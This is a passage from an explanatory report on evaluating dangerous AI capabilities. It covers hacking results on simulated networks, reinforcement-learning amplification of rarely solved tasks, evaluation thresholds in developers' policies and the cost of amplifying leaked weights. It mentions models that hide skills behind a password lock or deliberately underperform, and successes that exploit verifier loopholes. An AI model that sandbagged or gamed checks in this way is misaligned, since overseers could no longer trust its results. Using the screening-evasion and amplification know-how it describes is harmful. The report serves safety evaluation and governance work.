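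The mathematics result shows that a near-zero success rate can block RL even when the model has the whole skill. If an evaluator runs RL on a task the model never solves and sees no progress, the model may therefore still have the skill. A few good demonstrations are a better test for a hidden ability, where someone can produce them. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it tried to teach gpt-oss from a stronger model's successes, although the examples came from easier challenges. The lack of improvement makes it less likely that gpt-oss had a well-developed but hidden ability to solve professional challenges.

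The locked models may make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues used fine-tuning to add the password rule to ordinary pretrained models, and later fine-tuning can often undo such a recent change. In a much smaller experiment, they compared this with models that had learned the rule from the start of training. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to recover to the same extent, though the total was still small. The models in this experiment had just 18 million parameters and only had to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. An ordinary model's dangerous skill could also be incomplete, leaving less to recover.

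### Tests of open models in 2026

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, so tests of the released version may understate what people will do with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". In assessments published that year, developers differed in how extensively they tested for this.

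Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the assessment of two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned variants of both, reasoning that refusals are not a lasting safeguard because users can remove an open model's safety training. External testers also examined the models for dangerous abilities. They found no capabilities that would meaningfully add to the real-world risk from existing open models, and no safeguards that were meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards. This comparison doesn't show how much Inkling could improve with more training.

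*Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, made a narrower change by removing refusals. It evaluated these modified versions alongside the normal release candidates on every test that assumed a malicious user. Two parts of the Swiss defence ministry also had early access, one for a general risk assessment and the other to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Removing refusals shows what the model can already do, but not whether further training would make occasional successes reliable, which was the purpose of the RL in OpenAI's study.

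Such a test would have been useful for Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company's protocol for its own biology and cyber tests included no adversarial fine-tuning. One biology test asked an agent to prepare designs that would pass DNA-synthesis screening software, without anyone ordering or making the DNA. Beam averaged 27.9% on the ten tasks, which placed it eleventh of 13 models. When Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each task, Beam's score rose to 51.6% and it moved up to fifth.

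Reflection AI concluded that Beam could produce relatively strong solutions but was inconsistent in both choosing a strategy and carrying it out. This resembles the case where Anthropic expected a little more work to make a model reliable. But grading errors can also raise the best-of-three score. Each attempt's score was the average of marks from three language models, and picking the highest-scoring attempt favours those that were marked too generously. With only ten tasks, one or two unusually good attempts could account for much of the rise.

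On a related design task with automatic checks, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts (82%) and solved all ten targets at least once. Four of the five failures were faulty designs and one was a refusal. At that success rate, an attacker who could run the same checks would need only a few attempts per target. Further training could make a much bigger difference on the screening task, where Beam's successes were less consistent and the test relied on language models to recognise them.

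## How rarely solved tasks fared with later models

Few researchers have trained a model further on a dangerous task it rarely solved. But evaluators often give new models the tests that earlier ones failed or only occasionally passed, and the results show how long it took for models to pass routinely. UK AISI published a series of such results in 2026 from cyber ranges that simulate company networks.

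### A small, weakly defended network

The Last Ones is a network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders and is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. UK AISI later reported results for a newer checkpoint of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed reported Kimi K3's result and those of the best closed models, whose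 weights are private.

| Model | Month reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| The two best publicly available closed models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The best models thus improved quickly, from no successes with Opus 4.6, released in February, to six or seven in ten attempts by July. But seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could also be partly luck. If both had a 45% success rate, results at least as far apart as 3 and 6 successes would occur about a quarter of the time. A second network, Cooling Tower, gives more reason to think the newer version was better.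 The first version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Partial progress gave some warning before the first complete attack. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the leading American models in the July comparison averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so these averages understate the improvement.

Success rates took longer to rise on UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in an average of 73% of attempts across the challenges.

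### A hardened network

UK AISI expected its next network, Zero Energy, to remain difficult for much longer. It simulates a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), UK AISI explained that the network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Three OpenAI models attempted it, with the time and cost figures coming from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*:

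| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row rule out a success rate below 78% at 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so models went from no recorded successes to reliable success in about four months. The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a solution until the following year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

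None of the three models recorded a low but nonzero success rate on Zero Energy, so there were no rare successes to serve as a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some chance of success that the test missed. If it failed twelve attempts, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), UK AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

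The two Astra models also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. UK AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks. But the models had no internet access, and UK AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of what they can do.

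The improvement was large but less complete on a wider set of tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber test, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. GPT-6 Astra still failed 62% of the challenges, though it completed Zero Energy every time.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. The 80% horizon is shorter, and the gap between the two roughly measures how far occasional success is from reliable success.

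To estimate both horizons, METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. If t is the time a human needs and h is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

odds of success = (h/t)^b

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/b) times the 80% horizon. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on any given task. If b is 2, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes and each doubling multiplies the odds by four.

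Using METR's results on software tasks since late 2024, UK AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The table shows how long a typical task would take to reach an 80% success rate if both horizons kept doubling every 4.2 months:

| Starting success rate | If the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon | If it is twice the 80% horizon |
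|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 22 months | 11 months |
| 1% | 36 months | 18 months |
| 0.1% | 50 months | 25 months |

By this calculation, models need one to two years of ordinary progress to go from solving a task one time in ten to solving it reliably. The success rate on Zero Energy rose much faster. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had a 22% chance of solving it and GPT-6.2 Astra only a 78% chance, that increase would have taken 8 to 15 months at METR's pace, but it took about four months.

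One reason is that a time horizon, like a benchmark score, is an average over many tasks. The curve looks the same whether a model solves every one-hour task half the time or always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Success on a single task can therefore rise much more steeply than the curve, and the gap between the two horizons can make a model look less consistent than it is.

Progress in hacking may also have been faster than METR's software trend. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

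UK AISI's tasks are now too short to measure the newest models' time horizons well. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute cyber tasks 80% of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Under the same limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts at least eight hours. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the results do not show where the model would start to fail.

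GPT-5.5 completed five of those six tasks every time under the token limit. When UK AISI removed the limit, the model completed the sixth every time too, without further training. The limit had been holding down its success rate on that task. A token limit may also be holding down success rates on The Last Ones, since UK AISI expects performance there to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

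### What post-training adds

Later models combine many changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from post-training alone. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for measuring post-training improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which the original training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score, a technique that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5.

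Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. How much this would help with a rarely solved task depends on how success on that task responds to training compute. Suppose the odds of success rise in proportion to compute:

| Starting success rate | After a gain of 5 | After a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |

On this assumption, a single strong technique makes a model fairly close to reliable on a task it solves one time in ten, but the model will still rarely solve a task it solves one time in a hundred. Combining techniques could do more, but the gains do not simply multiply, because two techniques may fix the same mistakes. The survey covered prompting, tools and scaffolding as well as fine-tuning, and it predates the long RL training that modern models receive before release. Someone who trains such a model further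 gets only the gains that its developer has not already made. For instance, OpenAI tried to improve gpt-oss at hacking and achieved almost nothing.

The two versions of Mythos Preview offer newer evidence, though the gain between them has not been converted into training compute. According to Epoch AI, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the April version was much stronger. UK AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". If the versions share the same original training, further post-training produced the difference. But UK AISI did not describe what had changed between the checkpoints it tested or what the change cost. Anthropic also has far more money and expertise than most attackers.

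### Later models and cheap amplification

A higher success rate in a later model does not show that a little further training would have amplified the earlier one. GPT-6 Astra may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in its original training, its post-training and the way it uses tools, and any of these could explain its success on Zero Energy. Sol also belongs to a different, cheaper OpenAI product line, so part of the jump may reflect the difference between a cheaper model and a more expensive one.

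The choice of tests also biases the evidence toward fast rises in success rates. Evaluators build new tests to be slightly too hard for current models, so the next generation is likely to solve them. A random selection of tasks that models rarely solve would probably include more that stay unsolved for years. Slow progress could also be misleading, because a task might stay hard for several generations if developers never trained their models for it, and a determined attacker might still make quick progress.

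Attackers can also gain reliability by waiting for better open models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it was less than seven months behind. An attacker who can wait half a year may therefore get a better model free, which makes amplifying an old one less attractive. But UK AISI cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps as quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

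Kimi K3 would be a good subject for a direct test, because it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and anyone can train it. Researchers could train it with RL on similar networks, keep the tools and token limit the same, and count its successes on The Last Ones again. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' small models, 690 attempts gave even odds of take-off at a 10% success rate. A full-length attempt by GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 690 attempts at that price would cost about $32,000. Large models may need far more or far fewer attempts. The researchers would also have to build enough practice networks to keep the model from memorising one attack, and that could cost more than the attempts.

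## Where to set evaluation thresholds

Developers usually have to decide how to protect a model before anyone can run an experiment like that. Their policies name capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make the current safeguards inadequate, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Since nobody can safely test for most of these abilities directly, developers need evaluation thresholds, which are results on safer tasks at which they will act. If an evaluation threshold is too low, they restrict harmless models, and if it is too high, they may release a dangerous one.

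### The sixfold buffer

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to set a specific gap between the two kinds of threshold. It planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. It wanted the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If danger began at 6 units, the tests would trigger at 1. A model that narrowly missed the trigger would have just under 4 units at its next test, so Anthropic would catch it before it became dangerous. The company also planned tests every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model without another large training run.

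Anthropic set its bar at half of the autonomy tasks to create this buffer, but the policy doesn't include a calculation linking that bar to a sixfold difference in compute. The link depends on how fast success rates rise with compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a 50% success rate, or odds of 1 to 1. If the odds rise in proportion to effective compute, a model with one-sixth of the compute has odds of 1 to 6, or a 14% success rate. If the odds rise with the square of compute, it has odds of 1 to 36, or a 2.7% success rate. The right threshold for a sixfold buffer could therefore be either 14% or 2.7%.

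If a model triggered a test and stronger security was ready, Anthropic would activate it and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests. If the model really was close to being dangerous, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

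### What later versions kept and dropped

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. According to the changelog, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold compute interval between tests but lengthened the time interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

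Good results on the autonomy tasks would also no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, though they would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not need those safeguards. By its later judgement, a model that crossed the 2023 threshold would have triggered them unnecessarily.

Anthropic's review of the policy's first year also found gaps in its testing. Some evaluations had left out best-of-n or prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. The company considered the risk small. Still, a buffer is of little use if weak elicitation reduces it by an unknown amount.

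By May 2025, Anthropic had a more detailed elicitation standard. Evaluators had to test models without safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The policy allowed for the possibility that someone would steal a model in the months after testing and improve it with widely accessible methods. Anthropic acknowledged that such improvements were very difficult to estimate and asked only for informal forecasts.

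The minimum fine-tuning would fix refusals and clumsy tool use, but it did not include practice on tasks like those in the test. A model that knew the steps of an attack but executed them unreliably could therefore still score low. The 2025 policy addressed this uncertainty by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic would then have had to explain why a few scattered successes were not a concern, whereas the 2023 rule required no response to them.

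### The frameworks in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, describes most of its capability thresholds in words. It does not set a pass rate for dangerous tasks, a fixed buffer or a list of required elicitation steps. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

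Anthropic's main commitment is now to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research organisation, considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. Without a fixed pass rate, outsiders also have a harder time telling when Anthropic should have acted.

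OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also defines its two thresholds, High and Critical, in words. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI says it tests models during development and before release to measure the full extent of their capabilities.

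OpenAI first applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it restricted the model because it could not rule out that level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then explained how the company reached its final decision. The model had scored 100% on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because that test might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI built another from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts assess the model on hardened software. OpenAI gave no cut-off score for any of these tests. A cut-off was hardly necessary with results this strong, but the case offers little guidance for a model that succeeds only occasionally.

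OpenAI is also changing its rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thinks the framework fits the systems it is building. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind pairs dangerous capability levels with alert thresholds that a model is expected to cross before it reaches those levels. Google DeepMind also aims to test models with suitable scaffolding and other aids, so that the results reflect what people could build with the models.

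The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, and must at least match what relevant attackers could do. They must also leave a safety margin for tests that understate a model's abilities and for improvements after testing. The code does not set the size of the margin. Neither the code nor any of the three companies' frameworks states a success rate at which a developer must act.

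### Four possible thresholds

A developer who wants a numerical rule could choose among several designs that treat amplification differently. Suppose a test has 20 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the developer would consider a model dangerous if an attacker could get it to succeed half the time on such tasks. A full-length run by GLM-5.2 on a simulated network costs $46, and at that price the 200 attempts would cost $9,200.

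Under a low-pass-rate threshold, the developer acts if the model solves at least half of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. This extends Anthropic's 2023 rule to more tasks to reduce noise. A model with a true success rate of 10% on every task would trigger the rule about 95% of the time, and one with a 3% rate about 2% of the time. The rule depends on training usually being able to raise a 10% success rate, so it gives a false alarm if the successes are lucky guesses or if training cannot build on them. It also usually misses a model that succeeds 3% of the time but would improve quickly with further training.

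The developer can set **a high pass rate with a margin**, treating an average success rate of 50% as dangerous but acting at 14% to allow for progress before the next test. This assumes that success rates rise predictably with compute and that attackers will not improve the model much faster than the developer does. The developer would act on a model that always solves three of 20 tasks and never solves the rest, because it averages 15%, although further training might add nothing. If a model jumps from no successes to reliable success between two tests, as OpenAI's models did on Zero Energy, the developer gets no early warning.

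**Pass@k at a stated budget.** The developer chooses a number of attempts that an attacker could afford, here 100 per task, and acts if the model solves at least half of the tasks within that number. This design makes no assumption about training, but it assumes that the attacker can keep trying and recognise a success. It therefore overstates the danger to a system that locks out an intruder after one mistake. It also misses an attacker who spends the budget on training instead of repeated attempts. Running all 100 attempts on every task would cost $92,000, though testing on a task can stop at the first success.

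**The developer can set the threshold on success after a fixed amount of training.** It trains a copy of the model on separate practice tasks and acts if the copy then succeeds at least half the time on the original 20 tasks. This measures amplification directly, so it requires the fewest assumptions about what a low success rate means. The developer still has to assume that its training method, practice tasks and budget are about as good as an attacker's. The test gives a false alarm if the practice tasks resemble it more than they resemble real targets, and it misses a danger if the training is too short. This design is the most expensive because someone has to build the practice tasks. The developer may also have to guard the trained copy, which may be more dangerous than the original.

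### Three successes in 200 attempts

Suppose a model takes this test and succeeds three times in 200 attempts, for an average success rate of 1.5%. The four designs would give these results:

| Evaluation threshold | Result so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | One to three of 20 tasks | No action |
| Average success rate of 14% | 1.5% | No action |
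| Half of the tasks solved within 100 attempts | 5% to 78%, depending on the tasks | Unclear |
| 50% success after training | Not yet measured | Unclear |

The result is far below the low-pass-rate threshold, which requires ten solved tasks. It is also well below the 14% line, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3% if the attempts are independent. But if the odds of success rise with the square of compute, the line moves to 2.7%, which is inside that interval, so the evaluator could no longer be confident that the model was below the line.

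Pass@100 depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If every task has a 1.5% success rate, the model would solve 78% of the tasks within 100 attempts at each. If one task has a 30% rate and the others are impossible, the model would solve only that task, or 5% of the total. The evaluator can begin to distinguish these cases without running more attempts by checking which tasks the model solved. If all tasks had equal rates, three successes would fall on three different tasks about 87% of the time and on the same task only about 0.2% of the time.

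Suppose the successes fell on three different tasks. The model might have a 1.5% chance on every task, or a 10% chance on those three and none on the others. To find out which, the evaluator could make 35 more attempts at each of the 17 unsolved tasks, 595 in total, for about $27,000. If all the rates are 1.5%, the model would solve about seven more tasks, bringing the total to ten and triggering the pass@100 threshold. If all 595 attempts fail, the average rate on those tasks is below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. Even if that chance were spread evenly, the model would on average solve fewer than seven of them within 100 attempts each, and the total would stay below ten. The evaluator could then decide against action without paying for all 2,000 attempts.

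Reading the failed attempts might change the decision for less money. Suppose the model refused in 180 of the 197 failures. That leaves 20 attempts in which it tried, and it succeeded in three of them, or 15%, just above the 14% line. The model may have refused on the harder tasks, and 20 attempts is a small sample, so the evaluator should stop the model from refusing and repeat the test before relying on that figure. A low score may also mean that the model deliberately underperformed, in which case OpenAI's framework calls for better elicitation or a conservative upper estimate of its ability.

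The evaluator needs to check the successes just as carefully. If two of the three successes exploited a loophole in the verifier, the model has one real success in 200 attempts, and the evaluator would have to fix the verifier before running any training test.

Partial progress could show how close failed attempts came to success. Suppose the model must complete five stages to finish each task. If the stages are equally hard and independent, a 1.5% success rate means that the model completes each stage about 43% of the time. Raising that to 87% would raise its overall success rate to 50%, and training on the stages separately might achieve this. But if nearly every attempt fails only at the fifth stage, improvement depends on whether the model can learn that stage. The evaluator can test it separately, as in Google DeepMind's milestone method.

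A short training run is the most direct check, but only if it is long enough. If Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' take-off curve applied here, with a 1.5% success rate on every practice task and groups of 16, the figures would be:

| Practice attempts | Chance that training takes off | Cost of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | $46,000 |
| 2,600 | 50% | $120,000 |
| 6,000 | 90% | $276,000 |

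A probe of 1,000 attempts has only a 15% chance of take-off, so a failed one should hardly change the decision. If a probe succeeds and the model also improves on test tasks it did not practise, the decision should change at once, because the developer would then have seen amplification happen. The curve comes from very small models, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how long a probe should be.

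The original 200 attempts alone can show that the model rarely succeeds now, but not that it would stay unreliable after further training. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required the developer to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, unless it could make a convincing case with other evidence.

### How low the trigger should be

The argument for a low trigger is that the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. A developer can lift a needless restriction within days, but it cannot recall weights that someone has stolen or that it has published itself. Let q be the probability that an attacker could cheaply make the model dangerous, F the cost of restricting a harmless model and M the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one. Restricting the model costs (1 − q)F on average, and leaving it unrestricted costs qM, so restriction is the better choice when

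q > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when q, the probability of cheap amplification, is above 4.8%. The threshold falls to 2% if a miss is 50 times as bad. A success rate that leaves even a small chance of cheap amplification can therefore justify precautions.

But false alarms have drawbacks too. OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models uses roughly 20% more computing, according to Constantin. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and expected the model's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work. If a low threshold repeatedly caused such expense and disruption over models that turned out to be harmless, a company would have a strong incentive to weaken its policy.

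Success rates also only weakly predict which tasks will improve with training, at least in mathematics, so a low trigger may do little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose that 10% of the models a developer tests could become dangerous with little further training, and that the trigger goes off for 80% of those and 40% of the rest. The chance that a model is in the dangerous group is then 18% after an alarm and 3.6% without one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model only after an alarm. If it is 50 times as bad, the developer should restrict the model either way. Lowering the trigger further would not help, so the developer needs a more informative test, such as one that includes training.

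A low trigger is therefore easiest to justify as a reason to investigate and take inexpensive precautions. For the model with three successes in 200 attempts, a developer could tighten security around the weights immediately, since doing so after a theft would be too late. It could then read the transcripts and make the 595 further attempts before deciding whether to restrict paying customers. Publishing the weights should require stronger evidence, including a training test long enough to have had a good chance of success, because the developer cannot take them back.

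## What low success rates mean if model weights leak

If a developer offers a model only through its own service and the model proves more dangerous than its success rate implied, the developer can ban users, add filters or withdraw the model. These measures don't affect anyone who has a copy of the weights.

Monitoring can make a low success rate an obstacle. Suppose a service detects 1% of failed attempts at a dangerous task and permanently bans the user. The user has a 92% chance of succeeding before a ban if the model's success rate is 10%, but only a 9% chance if it is 0.1%. On a private machine, the user would eventually succeed in both cases, given a way to recognise success and enough money for the attempts.

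Someone with the weights can also train the model in any way and apply methods that nobody had invented when the developer tested it. The success rate on the day of a leak is therefore closer to a minimum than to a fixed property of the model. Better tools alone can raise it. Mercor, a company that sells training data, describes RL on open models in *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026). It reports that repairing the software through which a 35-billion-parameter model worked on office tasks raised the model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% before any training.

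### Theft and open release

Theft gives one group a copy of the weights that few others have. The developer may not notice, and its safeguards still apply to everyone except the thief. If the thief then publishes the weights, the result is much the same as an open release. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, involving models from Meta and Mistral.

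An open release reaches people who could never have stolen the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over three million times a month. Most users have legitimate purposes, such as running a model on private data or studying its safety, but an attacker benefits from the tools that others build for a popular model. Some companies also supply the hardware for training. On one such service, Tinker, generating a million tokens costs $12.81 with the open model Kimi K2.6 and $1.54 with gpt-oss-120b, according to Fireworks' *RL rollout cost comparison vs Tinker*. The service can refuse a suspicious customer, but the customer can then rent chips and train the model privately. Someone who stole secret weights would have to train privately from the start or risk exposing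 the theft.

Unlike a victim of theft, a developer planning an open release can proceed in stages. It can give a small group access first, or keep part of the model on its own servers while users run the rest. Casper and colleagues list the second option as an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing part of a large model. RAND points out that securing any particular copy has no value once all the weights are public.

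### Who could steal the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) that would probably stop each class:

| Security level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers |
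| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attacks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

Most attackers who could defeat strong security could also afford to amplify the stolen model's dangerous capabilities. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and a $6 million training effort would be about 1% of that. A low success rate is therefore little reassurance if a state steals the weights. The cost of amplification matters more if security is weak or the weights are public.

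At SL2, a developer keeps its weights on servers and off local devices. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies still sometimes stored weights on their laptops, though this was becoming less common. At SL3, the developer must also limit what its own employees can do, for example by letting them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

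Later work extends RAND's scheme. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the scheme's top level, designed for AI data centres where staff still need to work productively. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the knowledge behind a model, such as how its developer trained it. That knowledge could help a thief amplify a rare success, and it is harder to protect than a file because an employee can share some of it in a short conversation. In another report, RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, and concluded that a working regime needs competent leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance.

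### What amplification would still require

An attacker with the weights still needs hardware. Running a model is cheap, at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, according to RAND. Training a very large one takes hundreds of data-centre chips, but an attacker can rent them. Prime Intellect, which makes training software, reports in *RL at 1T Scale* that it used RL to train GLM-5, an open model with roughly 800 billion parameters, on software tasks. The training ran on 28 machines with Nvidia's H200 chips, and each step used 256 attempts and took less than five minutes.

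With the usual eight chips per machine, that is 224 chips. Jarvislabs, which rents out H200s, lists a price of $4.59 per chip per hour in *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), so the whole cluster would cost about $1,030 an hour. The largest cloud companies charge more than twice as much. Chips listed as available may also have a waiting list, which could delay an attacker who needs hundreds at once. An earlier Prime Intellect project used 512 H200s to train a smaller model, with just over 100 billion parameters, so model size alone does not determine cluster size.

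Suitable training tasks can cost more than the chips. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, on 1,928 expert-written tasks in consulting, banking and law. If each task took an expert four hours at $100 an hour, the set would cost about $770,000. Anyone can buy or copy ordinary programming exercises, but an attacker would have more trouble hiring experts to write openly dangerous tasks.

The verifier also has to work. Before the main run, Mercor tried to train a model to master 32 tasks, to confirm that it could learn from them. The model learned poorly on tasks that the verifier graded by comparing files before and after an attempt. Once Mercor replaced the comparison software, the model could learn those tasks. A less experienced team might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

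Finding faults like this takes skilled staff. Mercor's engineers read records of failed attempts to find problems such as a presentation-editing tool that reported nothing even when it had worked. They also had to keep hundreds of attempts running at once without disconnections. But Mercor has published its training script, and Prime Intellect's software can start a run on GLM-5.1 with one command. Releases like these reduce the expertise that later teams need, including teams of attackers.

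### Software and laboratory work

An attacker can automatically check hacking attempts on private copies of a program or network. Checks take seconds, and thousands can run in parallel. The main delay is the attempt itself, which took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of more than 15 hours on UK AISI's hardest network.

In biology, testing a plan can take weeks, even if a model wrote it in minutes. Suppose one laboratory check takes a week and a group can run 20 at a time. Checking 690 attempts would take about eight months, 3,800 would take almost four years, and 35,000 would take more than 30. Experts or another model could discard the worst plans before testing, but RL would then reward whatever those judges rated highly, including mistakes stated confidently.

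This obstacle limits practical success, not factual knowledge. An attacker can teach a model facts by fine-tuning it on documents, without a laboratory or a verifier. The model may then answer questions much better while its plans still fail for reasons that no document explains. Scores on biology questions can therefore rise cheaply after a leak without a matching rise in the chance that someone completes the work.

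### An illustration of the cost

By the estimate from Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiments, even odds of take-off would require about 690 attempts at a 10% success rate, 3,800 at 1% and 35,000 at 0.1%. To price them, the table uses the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on that hardest network and UK AISI's figures for two open models that used 100 million tokens on a simulated network:

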